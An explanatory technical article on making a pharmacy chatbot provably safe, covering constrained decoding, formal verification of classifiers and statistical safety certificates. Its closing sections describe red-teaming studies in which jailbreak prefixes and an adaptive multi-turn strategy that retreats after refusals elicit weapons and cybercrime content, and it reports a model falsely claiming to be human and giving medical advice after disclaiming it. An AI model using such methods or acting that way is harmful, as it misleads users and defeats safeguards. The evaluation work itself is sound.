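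Truncating a reply can make it unsafe as well as break its format. If the approved reply is "You can drink wine with this only if your pharmacist agrees", cutting it off after "this" leaves "You can drink wine with this", which nobody approved.

### How masking changes the odds

Masking can make an unlikely reply common. Suppose a user asks the helpline whether they can drink wine with a painkiller, and the only allowed replies are a plain "Yes" and a plain "No". The model starts its reply with "Yes" with probability 0.9 and with "No" with probability 0.1. After "No" it always ends the reply, but after "Yes" it almost always adds a warning and ends the reply there with probability only 0.01. Without masking, the model therefore gives a plain "Yes" 0.9% of the time. Masking blocks the warning, which raises this to 90%.

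Without the restriction, the model produces A*x* with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and B*x* with probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Allowed replies therefore have a total probability of 0.109. Among them, A*x* has a share of 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8%, and B*x* has the other 92%.

Masking gives a very different result. Both A and B can lead to an allowed reply, so the mask leaves the first step unchanged and the software draws A 90% of the time. After A, the mask removes every option except *x*. The helpline therefore answers with an unqualified "Yes" 90% of the time, although the model would do so less than 1% of the time without the mask.

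*AdapTrack* (2025) compares the masked probabilities of two replies, and its formula shows where the distortion comes from. If *Z*ᵢ is the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step *i*, then

$$P_{\text{mask}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n},$$

where *x* is again the prompt and *y* the reply. For "Yes", this gives 0.009 / (1 × 0.01) = 0.9. The smaller the share of allowed tokens at some step, the more masking inflates a reply that passes through it.

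The exact correction weights each token by what is likely to come afterwards. Let *h*(*u*) be the probability that the model, without a mask, would turn the text *u* into an allowed reply. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the next-token probability from Bayes' rule:

$$P(v \mid x, u, \text{allowed}) = P(v \mid x, u)\,\frac{h(uv)}{h(u)}.$$

In the example, *h* is 0.109 for the empty text and 0.01 after "Yes", so the corrected probability of "Yes" is 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.109, again about 8%. Masking in effect replaces every nonzero *h* with 1.

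Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, observed the effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral, an openly available language model, for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. They then applied a grammar that allows only 00000 and the five-digit strings that begin with 1. The share of outputs ending in 1 fell to 30%, because whenever the model began with 0, the mask forced it to finish 00000. All eight allowed strings that end in 1 also begin with 1.

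### Methods that correct the distortion

Calculating *h* exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all allowed continuations, which is usually infeasible. The simplest alternative is rejection sampling, which draws complete replies without a mask and throws away the forbidden ones. The replies that remain have exactly the right probabilities, but there may be very few of them. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), only 2 of the 500 test files a model wrote for the database program SQLite satisfied the grammar.

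*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) presents CARS, a method that uses more information from each attempt. CARS records every forbidden token it could have drawn during the attempt and subtracts the probability of those tokens from later draws. In the wine example, after one rejected "Yes, but only a small glass", CARS records that 99% of what follows "Yes" is forbidden, reduces the weight of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.009, and from then on draws the two allowed replies in the right proportions. Real grammars are harder, and on some of the paper's test-file tasks CARS still rejected 70% to 95% of its samples after 100 draws, while an older adaptive method rejected over 99% even after 1,000.

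Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead start with a reply that masking has already made valid. Their algorithm cuts the reply at a random point, generates a new ending under the mask and decides at random whether to keep the new version. The acceptance rule favours versions that are likely under the model and compensates for those that masking proposes too often. Every version is valid, so the software can stop at any time. The probabilities approach the correct ones as the number of steps grows. If the algorithm always rewrites the whole reply, the share of "Yes" in the wine example falls from 90% to about 34% after ten steps and 16% after twenty.

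Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate *h* in advance in *The Parser Already Knows*. They draw 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar, record which are valid, and train a small model to predict validity from the next token and the state of the parser, the component that tracks where the output stands in the grammar. They weight the tokens that the mask allows by this prediction, so the proof by induction still applies. On 14 grammars for logical formulas, the full versions of their method came on average four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking did, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. They took at most 1.25 times as long as masking. The more elaborate version still did worse than plain masking on three of the 14 grammars, and masking also gave the best result on one of four database queries.

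Dang and colleagues estimate *h* with a hidden Markov model, a simpler kind of language model for which the sum is feasible. They keep several partial outputs at once, copying promising ones and dropping others. With 16 partial outputs, 71.6% of function calls were correct, compared with 69.7% under ordinary masking. The largest hidden Markov model made generation about ten times slower than without constraints. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the language model itself to adapt to the constraint. It generates outputs under the mask during training and rewards the better ones.

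What CARS learns about dead ends applies only to one prompt. This helps when someone wants many samples from that prompt, as in software testing, but a chatbot gets a new prompt with every message. The correction by Özgü and colleagues needs to be fitted only once per grammar, so it suits a helpline better, although they tested it on formulas and database queries, not on conversation.

A pharmacy with a short list of approved replies can sample from the model's exact distribution over them without these methods. For the scripted helpline's seven replies, the software can compute each reply's full probability with the product formula, divide each by the total, and draw one reply using the resulting probabilities. Distortion is a problem for sets too large to score one by one.

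### Allowed but wrong

Correcting the probabilities does not make the reply right. If the pharmacist would advise "Yes, but only one glass", neither "Yes" nor "No" conveys that, and a helpline that answers "No" 92% of the time is still wrong for the user. A mask can only remove options, so it cannot add a good answer to the set or identify which remaining answer is true.

In the function-call experiment by Dang and colleagues, all of the outputs were valid, but at best 71.6% were correct. The rest were well-formed calls with the wrong function or the wrong details, which other software would have accepted. Most of these errors come from the language model itself, and better sampling would have prevented few of them, because the results were converging on those of rejection sampling, which introduces no distortion.

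Smart Reply had a milder version of the same problem. When Kannan and colleagues tested it on emails whose real reply was in the response set, the network ranked that reply in its top ten 48% of the time. Many misses were probably harmless, because the set contains near-duplicates such as "Yes, I'll be there." and "Yes, I will be there." In a pharmacy, though, two equally well-written approved replies can give opposite advice.

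The objection matters for rule A but not for rule B. If no approved reply contains a dose, the model cannot break rule B, however poorly it chooses. But a learned model limited to the seven approved replies can still break rule A by answering "are you human?" with "Your order is on its way." The owner could switch to a narrower mask, which allows only the disclosure, whenever the software recognises the question.

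### Scripts and contracts

One response to the objection is to give the model smaller decisions. *Taming Large Language Models via Scripted Interactions* (Scotti, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a programming language in which a developer scripts the interaction and calls on a language model only at certain points, with a constraint on each answer. In one example, a program asks the model whether a message contains a query and allows only "yes" or "no". If the answer is yes, the program extracts the query, searches for documents and asks whether each one is relevant, again with two allowed answers.

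The helpline's script could prompt the model with "Is the user asking whether this is a human?" after every message. A "yes" would trigger the disclosure without any further decision by the model. A model checker could verify the script, and Scotti and colleagues suggest proving that an interaction always ends or that every part of it can be reached. They also suggest probabilistic model checking, which would combine the script with the model's measured accuracy on each question.

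This design closely resembles an intent-based chatbot with a language model as its classifier. Scotti and colleagues acknowledge the similarity to older virtual assistants, but argue that current models understand language better and are more flexible. They describe a planned language and report no experiments. Their document-search example ends with a free-form response from the model, and a proof about the script does not limit what that response contains.

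Contracts check the output after the model has produced it. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) adapts design by contract, a software engineering method in which programmers specify the conditions each component's input and output must meet. For the helpline, the contract might require a reply to contain no dose and to cite a leaflet from the pharmacy's collection. If a reply fails the check, the software sends the error message back to the model and prompts it for a corrected version, up to a fixed number of attempts.

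This kind of check can cover facts that no grammar can express, such as whether the leaflet exists. But the model may fail every attempt, so Leoveanu-Condrei describes contract satisfaction as probabilistic and estimates its rate from repeated runs. He multiplies the rates for groups of conditions to get an overall rate, treating the groups as independent, though he concedes they may not be. He leaves a machine-checked proof of the system to future work.

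Whether there is any guarantee depends on what the system does after the last failed attempt. Leoveanu-Condrei's system can return either the model's raw output, which may contain a dose, or a safe default. If the default satisfies the contract, as "Please ask our pharmacist" does, every message the user receives either has passed the check or is the default. Rule B then holds by construction, as far as the check can recognise a dose, and the success rate only affects how often users get a useful answer. A runtime monitor, which checks the whole conversation, could apply the same fallback to breaches that build up over several messages.

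### Handing over to a person

The default can also be to hand the conversation to a person. Scotti and colleagues include a person who steps in when the automatic process fails, while in Smart Reply and Agent Assist a person decides whether to send each suggestion. A user who sees three suggested replies can reject all of them, so a poor suggestion does little harm. Kannan and colleagues found it beneficial to suggest replies slightly too often. Tolerating poor suggestions would be dangerous in a helpline that sends its replies directly.

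A direct helpline needs a rule for when to hand over. It could hand over when the approved replies have similar probabilities, or when their total probability is very low, which suggests that the model would have said something else. In the wine example the total is 0.109, a sign that the two allowed answers don't fit the question. But a model can give a high probability to an approved reply that is wrong, and neither test would catch that. The owner could also have the helpline send a pharmacist every question it recognises as being about alcohol, regardless of the probabilities, but this would give the pharmacist more work.

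## Proofs about the neural network's response to reworded questions

An intent-based helpline obeys rule A only if its classifier recognises the question however the user phrases it. If the classifier is a neural network, verification tools can prove that it classifies infinitely many inputs the same way, provided someone can describe those inputs as a region of the network's input space.

### Sentences as points

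Before a classifier can process a message, an embedding model converts the message into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Each vector is a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and training tends to put sentences with similar meanings close together. The classifier is a second, usually much smaller network that computes a score for each class from the vector and picks the class with the highest score.

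A verifier receives the classifier *N*, a region *R* of the space and the verdict that the classifier should give there. For the question "are you human?", it has to prove

$$N_{\text{yes}}(x) - N_{\text{no}}(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every point } x \text{ in } R.$$

The region contains infinitely many points, so the verifier can't run the network on each one. Instead, it calculates a range that must contain the difference.

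### Interval bound propagation by hand

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to calculate these limits. It starts with the lowest and highest value of each input and works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take. A toy classifier with two inputs and three neurons is enough to show the method:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad s = h_1 - h_2.$$

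The first two neurons apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The third computes the difference *s* between the two scores, so a positive *s* means "the user is asking whether this is a human". Suppose "are you human?" has the vector (2, 1), and in the region around it *x*₁ ranges from 1 to 3 and *x*₂ from 0.5 to 1.5.

1. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 1.5 and 4.5. It is always positive, so *h*₁ has the same limits.
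2. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −0.5 and 2.5, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 2.5.
3. The lowest possible *s* is therefore 1.5 − 2.5 = −1, and the highest is 4.5 − 0 = 4.5.

These limits are sound, but they include negative numbers, so the proof fails. Yet the classifier is right everywhere in the region, because the true values of *s* run from 1 to 3. The limits became loose in the third step, where the method treats the two neurons as independent and combines their extremes, even though *h*₁ is 1.5 only if *x*₁ is 1 and *h*₂ is 2.5 only if *x*₁ is 3.

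The proof succeeds if the region is smaller. With half the width in each direction, the same three steps give limits of 0.5 and 3.5. The alternative is to keep track of how the neurons depend on the inputs. Within the original region, *h*₂ is never more than 5/6 (*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 5/12, the straight line that joins the two ends of its ReLU curve. Subtracting this line from *h*₁ gives

$$s \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{6}x_1 + \tfrac{11}{6}x_2 - \tfrac{5}{12} \;\ge\; \tfrac{2}{3},$$

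which is enough for the proof.

A third method finds the exact minimum by splitting the problem into two cases. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, the ReLU in *h*₂ changes nothing, *x*₁ cancels out, and *s* equals 2*x*₂, which is at least 1. Otherwise *h*₂ is zero and *s* equals *h*₁, which is at least 1.5. But every neuron whose input can be either positive or negative may double the number of cases. A layer of 128 such neurons has up to 2¹²⁸ cases, about 3 × 10³⁸, although good bounds let a verifier skip most of them.

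Casadio and colleagues report that interval bounds are the fastest method but also the loosest, and that these bounds cannot certify anything non-trivial beyond about ten layers. ERAN, an incomplete verifier, propagates linear bounds like the one above. Marabou, a complete verifier, splits neurons into cases and solves the resulting linear problems. α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with splitting.

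### The embedding gap

These methods come from image recognition, where regions are easier to interpret. An image is a list of pixel values, and changing each value slightly gives another image, so a proof about a small region covers real pictures. Sentences, however, are discrete. Infinitely many points lie between the vectors for "are you human?" and "are you a robot?", but there is no sentence halfway between the two, and no general procedure turns a point back into a sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between sentences and the vector space the embedding gap.

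Because of the gap, a proved region may contain no sentence except the one at its centre, or it may contain sentences with a different meaning. The researchers asked Vicuna, an openly available chatbot, to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", and one of its versions was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If the vectors for both sentences lie in a proved region, the classifier is guaranteed to classify both as questions about its identity, which is wrong for the second sentence even though the proof is correct.

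A failed proof is also hard to interpret. The counterexample is a point in the region, and if no sentence has that vector, no user can trigger the error.

A proof can stay closer to real text by allowing only word substitutions from a fixed list. Casadio and colleagues review work by Jia and colleagues, who used interval bounds to certify verdicts under such substitutions. If each word in an eight-word question has five permitted versions, a single proof can cover all 390,625 combinations. A user could type any of these, but they all keep the original sentence structure.

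### From rewordings to regions

Casadio and colleagues tested their method on two datasets that roughly match the helpline's two rules. R-U-A-Robot contains 6,800 messages, such as "I'm a man, what about you?", of which 2,720 call for the system to disclose what it is. Another 680 are ambiguous, and the researchers treated these as calling for disclosure too, because they preferred an unnecessary disclosure to a missing one. The second dataset has 1,417 medical and 1,500 non-medical queries from Reddit. A chatbot that recognises medical queries can avoid answering them.

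The researchers built their regions as follows:

1. Take a sentence from the class, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?"
2. Generate rewordings of it. Simple rules introduce typing errors, or delete, repeat and reorder words, while language models produce full paraphrases.
3. Embed the sentence and its rewordings.
4. Rotate the space so that the directions in which the sentences vary most line up with the axes.
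5. Draw the smallest box that contains all the points.

With six rewordings, for example, the box encloses seven points. The rotation helps because the box's sides have to be parallel to the axes, and a diagonal cloud of points would leave most of the box empty. The convex hull, the tightest convex shape around the points, would contain less empty space, but in the 30 dimensions the researchers used, the time to compute it grows with the 15th power of the number of points.

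For comparison, they also drew a cube of fixed size around each sentence, without using rewordings, and one large box around a whole class, which they shrank to exclude known sentences from the other class. The classifier had 30 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and two outputs, with about 4,200 adjustable parameters in total. It correctly classified 93.6% of the robot test set and 94.5% of the medical test set.

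The table shows two measures for the basic classifier, with ERAN as the verifier. Verifiability is the percentage of regions for which the verifier completes the proof. Generalisability is the percentage of newly generated rewordings whose vectors fall inside at least one region.

| Regions | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: new rewordings inside | Medical queries: regions proved | Medical queries: new rewordings inside |
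|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large box around the class | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |
| Cubes with sides of 0.1 | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Cubes with sides of 0.01 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Boxes around rewordings | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

Verifiability can be misleading on its own. ERAN verified almost all of the small cubes for medical queries, but those cubes contained only 10 of 11,209 new rewordings. Casadio and colleagues call such results "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". The large box contains many rewordings, but ERAN could prove nothing about it.

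Boxes around rewordings offer a better compromise, at least for medical queries. On average they have about 200 times the volume of the cubes with sides of 0.1, yet ERAN verified ten times as many of them. The shape of a region therefore matters as well as its size. For robot questions, the share verified rose only from 0% to 1.8%.

The generalisability figures in the table count every region, including those that ERAN failed to prove. So not all of the 47.7% of robot rewordings that fall inside a box have a guarantee.

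### Training a classifier for the proof

Adversarial training improved these results. In this method, an algorithm searches each box for the point where the network does worst, and the network is then trained to classify that point correctly. With Marabou as the verifier, this raised the share of proved boxes from 11.7% to 45.1% for word-level rewordings of robot questions, and from 61.6% to 82.2% for paraphrased medical queries. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell by only about one percentage point.

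Adding the rewordings to the training data is simpler but worked much less well. For the paraphrased medical queries, it reduced the share of proved boxes to 38.2%. A network can classify every rewording in a box correctly and still misclassify points between them, which a verifier also has to check.

In a later experiment with a wider mixture of rewordings, Casadio and colleagues found that 70.6% of reworded medical queries and 21.65% of reworded robot questions fell inside regions that Marabou had proved. They consider the second figure good enough for a robust filter because the robot dataset deliberately contains many different phrasings of the same question. However, these rewordings came from the same original sentences and the same kinds of generator as the boxes, so the share of real users' questions that would fall inside a proved region could be much lower.

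The rewordings were not always reliable. Two annotators judged 290 pairs of sentences and found that about 88% and 85% of the rewordings made by rules still belonged to the same class as the original, though they often disagreed about which ones did. Rewordings that no longer belonged to the class could stretch a box towards sentences that don't belong in it.

The researchers defined embedding error as the percentage of regions that contain at least one known sentence, or rewording of one, from the wrong class. It was at most 0.09%, or about three of the 3,400 robot regions, and zero for medical queries. The wrong-class sentences included "You a chump" and "You a liar", which resemble "You a robot" in form. This result is encouraging, but the measure can only detect wrong-class sentences that are already in the dataset.

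### safeNLP and the verification competitions

In 2024, Casadio and colleagues used their method to create safeNLP, the first language benchmark in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural-network verifiers. A benchmark consists of instances, each with a network, a property to prove or refute and a time limit. The limits can total at most six hours, so 1,000 instances would have an average limit of at most 21.6 seconds.

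Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) rank seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. At least four of them attempted the safeNLP benchmark. CORA and nnenum list it by name, and α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered every benchmark. The 2026 competition, for which Ladner and colleagues rank 13 tools, included it again as "safenlp_2024". α,β-CROWN won overall in both years.

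The scores are a poor measure of how hard safeNLP is. The organisers divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points, so the leader receives 100 whether it solved every instance or only a tenth of them. Casadio and colleagues made a more informative comparison by giving four tools the same adversarially trained classifier and the same medical paraphrases.

| Verifier | Shape of the regions | Regions proved |
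|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Boxes | 88.4% |
| Marabou | Boxes | 82.2% |
| ERAN | Boxes | 57.4% |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 55.7% |
| CORA | Boxes | 29.1% |

All rows use the same network, so the low figures for ERAN and CORA are due to loose bounds, as in the toy example, rather than a worse classifier. A zonotope is a shape that can have slanted sides, so it can fit the points more closely than a box. CORA proved almost twice as many regions with zonotopes, and the researchers expect that the two leading tools would also improve if they supported zonotopes.

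The 2026 competition also tightened its rules on rounding errors. Many verifiers use exact real numbers, but a computer rounds numbers when it runs the network, which can change the result close to the boundary between two verdicts. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the specification slightly, so a proof and a counterexample for the same instance could both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues now let a counterexample overrule a proof only if, when the organisers run the network, it meets the original specification exactly. For the helpline, a proof in exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for a message whose two scores are almost equal, unless the verifier also accounts for rounding.

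### A verified filter in front of a language model

Casadio and colleagues propose using a small verified classifier as a filter in front of a large language model. If the filter classifies a message as a question about the chatbot's identity, the system sends a fixed, human-written reply. All other messages go to the language model. On the helpline, any question whose vector lies in a proved region would receive the reply "You are chatting with a computer program", in line with the EU's disclosure duty, regardless of how the language model would have answered.

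The language model handled such questions badly by itself in their tests. They instructed Vicuna to reply only "I am a large language model" to questions about its nature, and it did so for 58% of them. It claimed to be human at least five times. It sometimes responded to medical queries by saying that it was not authorised to give medical advice and then giving some. Vicuna dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models, which would probably follow the instruction more often, but an instruction still doesn't guarantee compliance.

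The proof covers only the classifier, not the embedding model that turns a message into a vector. The smallest embedding model in the study is a neural network with 22 million parameters, and nothing is known in advance about where it will place a new phrasing. Once a message arrives, the software can compute its vector and check whether that vector lies in a proved region, but it can also simply run the classifier on the vector.

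The owner could get the same guarantee without a verifier by sending the disclosure whenever a vector falls inside one of the boxes. Casadio and colleagues mention a filter that uses only the proved regions, but recommend combining the regions with the classifier, which also catches questions outside them. Only ordinary testing can show how many it catches. In their tests, the basic classifier recognised 91.3% of robot questions but only 71.9% of reworded ones. Adversarial training raised these figures to 98.6% and 94.7%, but also caused more false alarms. On the reworded test set, about 19% of the messages flagged by the adversarially trained classifier were not questions about identity.

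Casadio and colleagues accept false alarms because an unnecessary disclosure is only inconvenient. A medical filter would be a bigger problem for a pharmacy, since most of its customers ask about medicines. The owner would need a narrower filter that recognises questions about doses. Even a perfect one would not enforce rule B, because the proof does not limit what the language model writes after a message gets through. If a user asks "What does the label say?", the filter may pass the question on, and the model may quote the dose.

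### Verifying transformers

The language models behind modern chatbots are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to weigh the parts of a text against each other. Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU layer because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and passes them through the softmax function. Splitting neurons into two cases therefore no longer leaves a linear problem.

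Researchers have made some progress with smaller transformers that classify text. Casadio and colleagues review an algorithm by Shi and colleagues that computes sound bounds through attention layers, and DeepT, which uses zonotopes to certify larger transformers against synonym substitution. By 2026, general-purpose tools could also handle transformers. Ladner and colleagues list them among the networks that α,β-CROWN supports, and the competition's benchmarks include a vision transformer, which classifies images.

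The size of language models remains the main obstacle. In 2025, Casadio and colleagues put the limit for the verifier α,β-CROWN at tens of millions of parameters. The basic version of BERT, a language model from 2018, has about 110 million, and current models have billions. The researchers doubt that verifiers will ever handle models that large, so they propose verifying a small filter instead.

Randomised smoothing works with larger models but gives a weaker guarantee. The software adds random noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each version and takes the most common result. If the results agree often enough, the software can infer statistically that no change to the input within a certain distance would alter the final result. Each guarantee has a chance of being wrong, typically 0.01%. It also applies only to the version of the classifier that adds noise and takes the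 most common result, so the deployed system has to do the same for every message. Researchers have applied the method to BERT and to Alpaca, a language model from 2023.

All of these methods certify a single classification, such as "this is a medical query". A proof about a written reply would have to cover every token the network generates. Wadhwa and colleagues avoid this difficulty by fixing the prompt and bounding the probability of the replies that can follow it.

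## Certificates from sampled conversations

An owner can hold many conversations with a language model, count the breaches, and use statistics to turn that count into a guarantee with a stated confidence level, even without being able to prove anything about the model's internals. The method needs no access to the model's weights, so the work required depends on the number of conversations and not on how the model works. If the owner tests the whole service, the guarantee also covers filters and other software around the model.

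### From a count to a bound

Suppose the pharmacy draws *n* conversations independently from one source, and the helpline breaks rule B in each with the same unknown probability *q*. The chance of seeing no breach at all is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* were 0.3%, a thousand conversations would all be clean with probability 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher *q* would make a clean record rarer still. An owner who concludes from a thousand clean conversations that *q* is below 0.3% is therefore using a procedure that goes wrong at most 5% of the time. For an error probability α, the upper limit after *n* clean samples is

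$$\bar{q} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}.$$

At 95% confidence the logarithm is almost exactly 3, so the limit is about three divided by the number of samples. Certifying a rate below 1% takes 299 clean conversations, below one in a thousand takes 2,995, and below one in a million takes about three million. Three million conversations of ten seconds each, run one after another, would take almost a year.

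The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, extends this reasoning to any number of breaches. If *x* of the *n* conversations contain a breach, its lower limit *q̲* and upper limit *q̄* solve

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\underline{q}^{\,k}(1-\underline{q})^{n-k} = \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k}\bar{q}^{\,k}(1-\bar{q})^{n-k} = \frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

At the upper limit, the probability of seeing *x* or fewer breaches is α/2, and at the lower limit, the probability of seeing *x* or more is also α/2. An owner who cares only about the upper limit can use α in place of α/2. The same thousand clean samples gave 0.53% earlier and 0.30% here because the earlier limit was two-sided at 99% confidence and this one is one-sided at 95%. A single breach in the thousand raises the one-sided limit to 0.47%, and three raise it to 0.77%.

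When testing finds no breaches, the lower limit is zero, which doesn't show how often a rare failure happens. Nazeri and colleagues also point out that the limits jump with each new failure. The stated confidence no longer holds if the owner watches the limits and stops testing when they look favourable, so the number of samples has to be fixed in advance.

### Writing down a distribution of prompts

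The calculation assumes independent samples from one distribution, and somebody has to say what that distribution is. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, present a programming language for doing so. A Lumos program starts from a graph. The nodes hold pieces of a prompt, such as drugs, diseases or whole questions, and the edges connect related pieces. Each run of the program has four steps:

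1. Draw nodes at random, using weights that the programmer chooses. The programmer can restrict a draw to neighbours of an earlier node.
2. Insert the text of the nodes into a template to make a prompt.
3. Send the prompt to the model.
4. Pass the response to a judge, which can be a simple rule, a trained classifier or another language model.

After *n* runs, Lumos computes a Clopper-Pearson interval or a similar bound from the verdicts. One example uses PrimeKG, a medical graph with about four million relations. The program picks a drug, a disease it treats and a disease for which it is dangerous, then generates a question about which drug fits the two diseases. A pharmacy could build dose questions the same way from its own stock list, though the weights would reflect the programmer's guess at what customers ask.

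Independence also requires that the judge not remember earlier conversations and that it behave the same way throughout the test. Lumos starts every run from the same program state, but it can't stop a company from updating the model behind a web service during the test.

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test Qwen-VL, a model that reads images and text, as an adviser to a self-driving car. They found with high confidence that it gave a safe response at most 10% of the time for right turns in the rain. They also found, at 95% confidence, that the small language model Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. For the email test, they sampled prompts and used the verifier BEAVER to compute bounds on the replies to each one. Both results certify that a model performs badly, which takes far fewer samples than certifying that it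 performs well.

Chaudhary and colleagues consider statistical certificates the strongest guarantees attainable in real deployments. They argue that verifiers that analyse a network's weights don't scale to deployed models and can't be run on proprietary ones. They also argue that some failures are inevitable among so many possible prompts, so it is more useful to measure how common failures are. This reasoning is convincing for proprietary models but less so for models with public weights, as their own use of BEAVER shows.

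### Sampling whole conversations

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, apply the method to conversations of five questions. They took 68 requests about chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. For each request, language models named related people or books (such as Alfred Nobel for explosives) and wrote milder questions around them, producing 100 questions per request. The researchers joined two questions with an edge if they were related but not near-duplicates, meaning that the cosine similarity of their embeddings, a measure of closeness in meaning, was between 0.4 and 0.8.

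A conversation is then a random sequence of questions, and the model sees the earlier exchanges each time it replies. Wang and colleagues define four distributions:

- **Random node with jailbreak** draws questions from the set without following edges. With probability 20%, it puts a jailbreak, a text meant to defeat safety training, in front of a question.
- **Graph path** moves along edges, so each question follows naturally from the last.
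- **Graph path with a harmful target** does the same but must end on a question close to the original request.
- **Adaptive with rejection** tends to move closer to the harmful request after an answer and further away after a refusal.

They sampled 50 conversations for each combination of request and distribution, and GPT-4o judged the responses. The table gives the 95% interval for the probability of a catastrophic response, taking the median across the 40 cybercrime requests.

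| Model | Random node with jailbreak | Adaptive with rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current models, but the method's limits have not changed. Fifty conversations per request are enough to show that DeepSeek-R1 has a high failure rate, but too few to show that Nova Premier has a very low one. Nova Premier's interval is the best any model could get, because 50 clean conversations still leave an upper bound of 7.1%. Lowering that bound to 1% with the same two-sided formula would take 368 clean conversations per request.

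Jailbreaks worked best against Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1, while the adaptive strategy worked better against Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b. Wang and colleagues explain that the safer models refuse some questions, roughly 15% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% for gpt-oss-120b, and that the adaptive strategy exploits these refusals by trying again from a milder question.

They also found that earlier exchanges can affect whether a model answers. In one case, gpt-oss-120b refused a question asked on its own but answered it after an exchange on the same subject. For DeepSeek-R1, the certified lower limit was more than five percentage points above the failure rate for single questions in 157 of 160 cybercrime tests. Part of this gap arises because a five-question conversation has five chances to go wrong. In a fairer comparison, with fixed five-question conversations, the lower limit exceeded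 the observed failure rate by more than five points in 22 of the 160 tests.

### Averages and conformal bounds

Wang and colleagues record a yes or a no for each conversation. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, use a graded score instead. A guardrail model *G*, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, gives the probability that reply *y* to prompt *x* is safe, and the risk is whatever remains:

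$$R_G(x, y) = 1 - G(\text{safe} \mid x, y).$$

They call their upper limit on this risk "conformal", after a family of methods that turn past scores into guarantees about new cases. In the simplest version, the pharmacy scores the helpline's replies to 99 past messages. If the next message comes from the same source, its reply is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so the chance that it scores higher than all the others is at most 1%. This requires only that the messages are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling all 100 would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but last year's messages are not exchangeable with a new one from someone who has spent an hour learning what the helpline refuses.

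C-SafeGen's own bound comes from inequalities due to Hoeffding and Bentkus, which in this form need independent samples, a stronger condition. Let *R̂* be the average risk on *N* calibration prompts and δ the permitted error probability. Hoeffding's inequality gives the limit *r* above *R̂* that solves

$$\hat{R}\ln\frac{\hat{R}}{r} + (1-\hat{R})\ln\frac{1-\hat{R}}{1-r} = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

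If every reply has a risk of zero, the solution is *r* = 1 − δ^(1/*N*), the same as for clean conversations. C-SafeGen uses the smaller of the limit from this equation and Bentkus's limit. With an average risk of 2% on 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, the smaller limit is about 3.2%.

The proof supports only a limit on the average risk, although the theorem is worded as if the limit applied to each reply, with probability at least 1 − δ. The average can be low even if a few replies carry a very high risk.

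C-SafeGen also changes how the model generates text. The guardrail checks each finished claim, roughly a sentence, and the software deletes and redraws any claim that looks unsafe. If it gets stuck, it adds noise to the model's internal state to get a different result. Even without this noise, redrawing one claim at a time shifts the relative probabilities of the accepted replies, as masking one token at a time does, because it favours openings that rarely lead to safe replies. Kang and colleagues state a theorem that these probabilities stay as they were in the original model when no noise is added, but this is not true in general. The risk bound still holds because it depends only on samples from the finished system.

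Kang and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two sets of harmful requests, adding suffixes optimised to break the models' safety training. Their decoding method had the lowest risk of the six they compared, and the measured average risks stayed below the certified limits. The method took about seven seconds per prompt, or under five with caching, while drawing ten replies and keeping the safest took more than 40 seconds. They also certified several settings of the method at an average risk below 10%, and all of them stayed below 10% in the tests. To allow for testing many settings at once, they divide δ among them, so with twenty settings and δ = 0.05, each has to pass at 0.25%.

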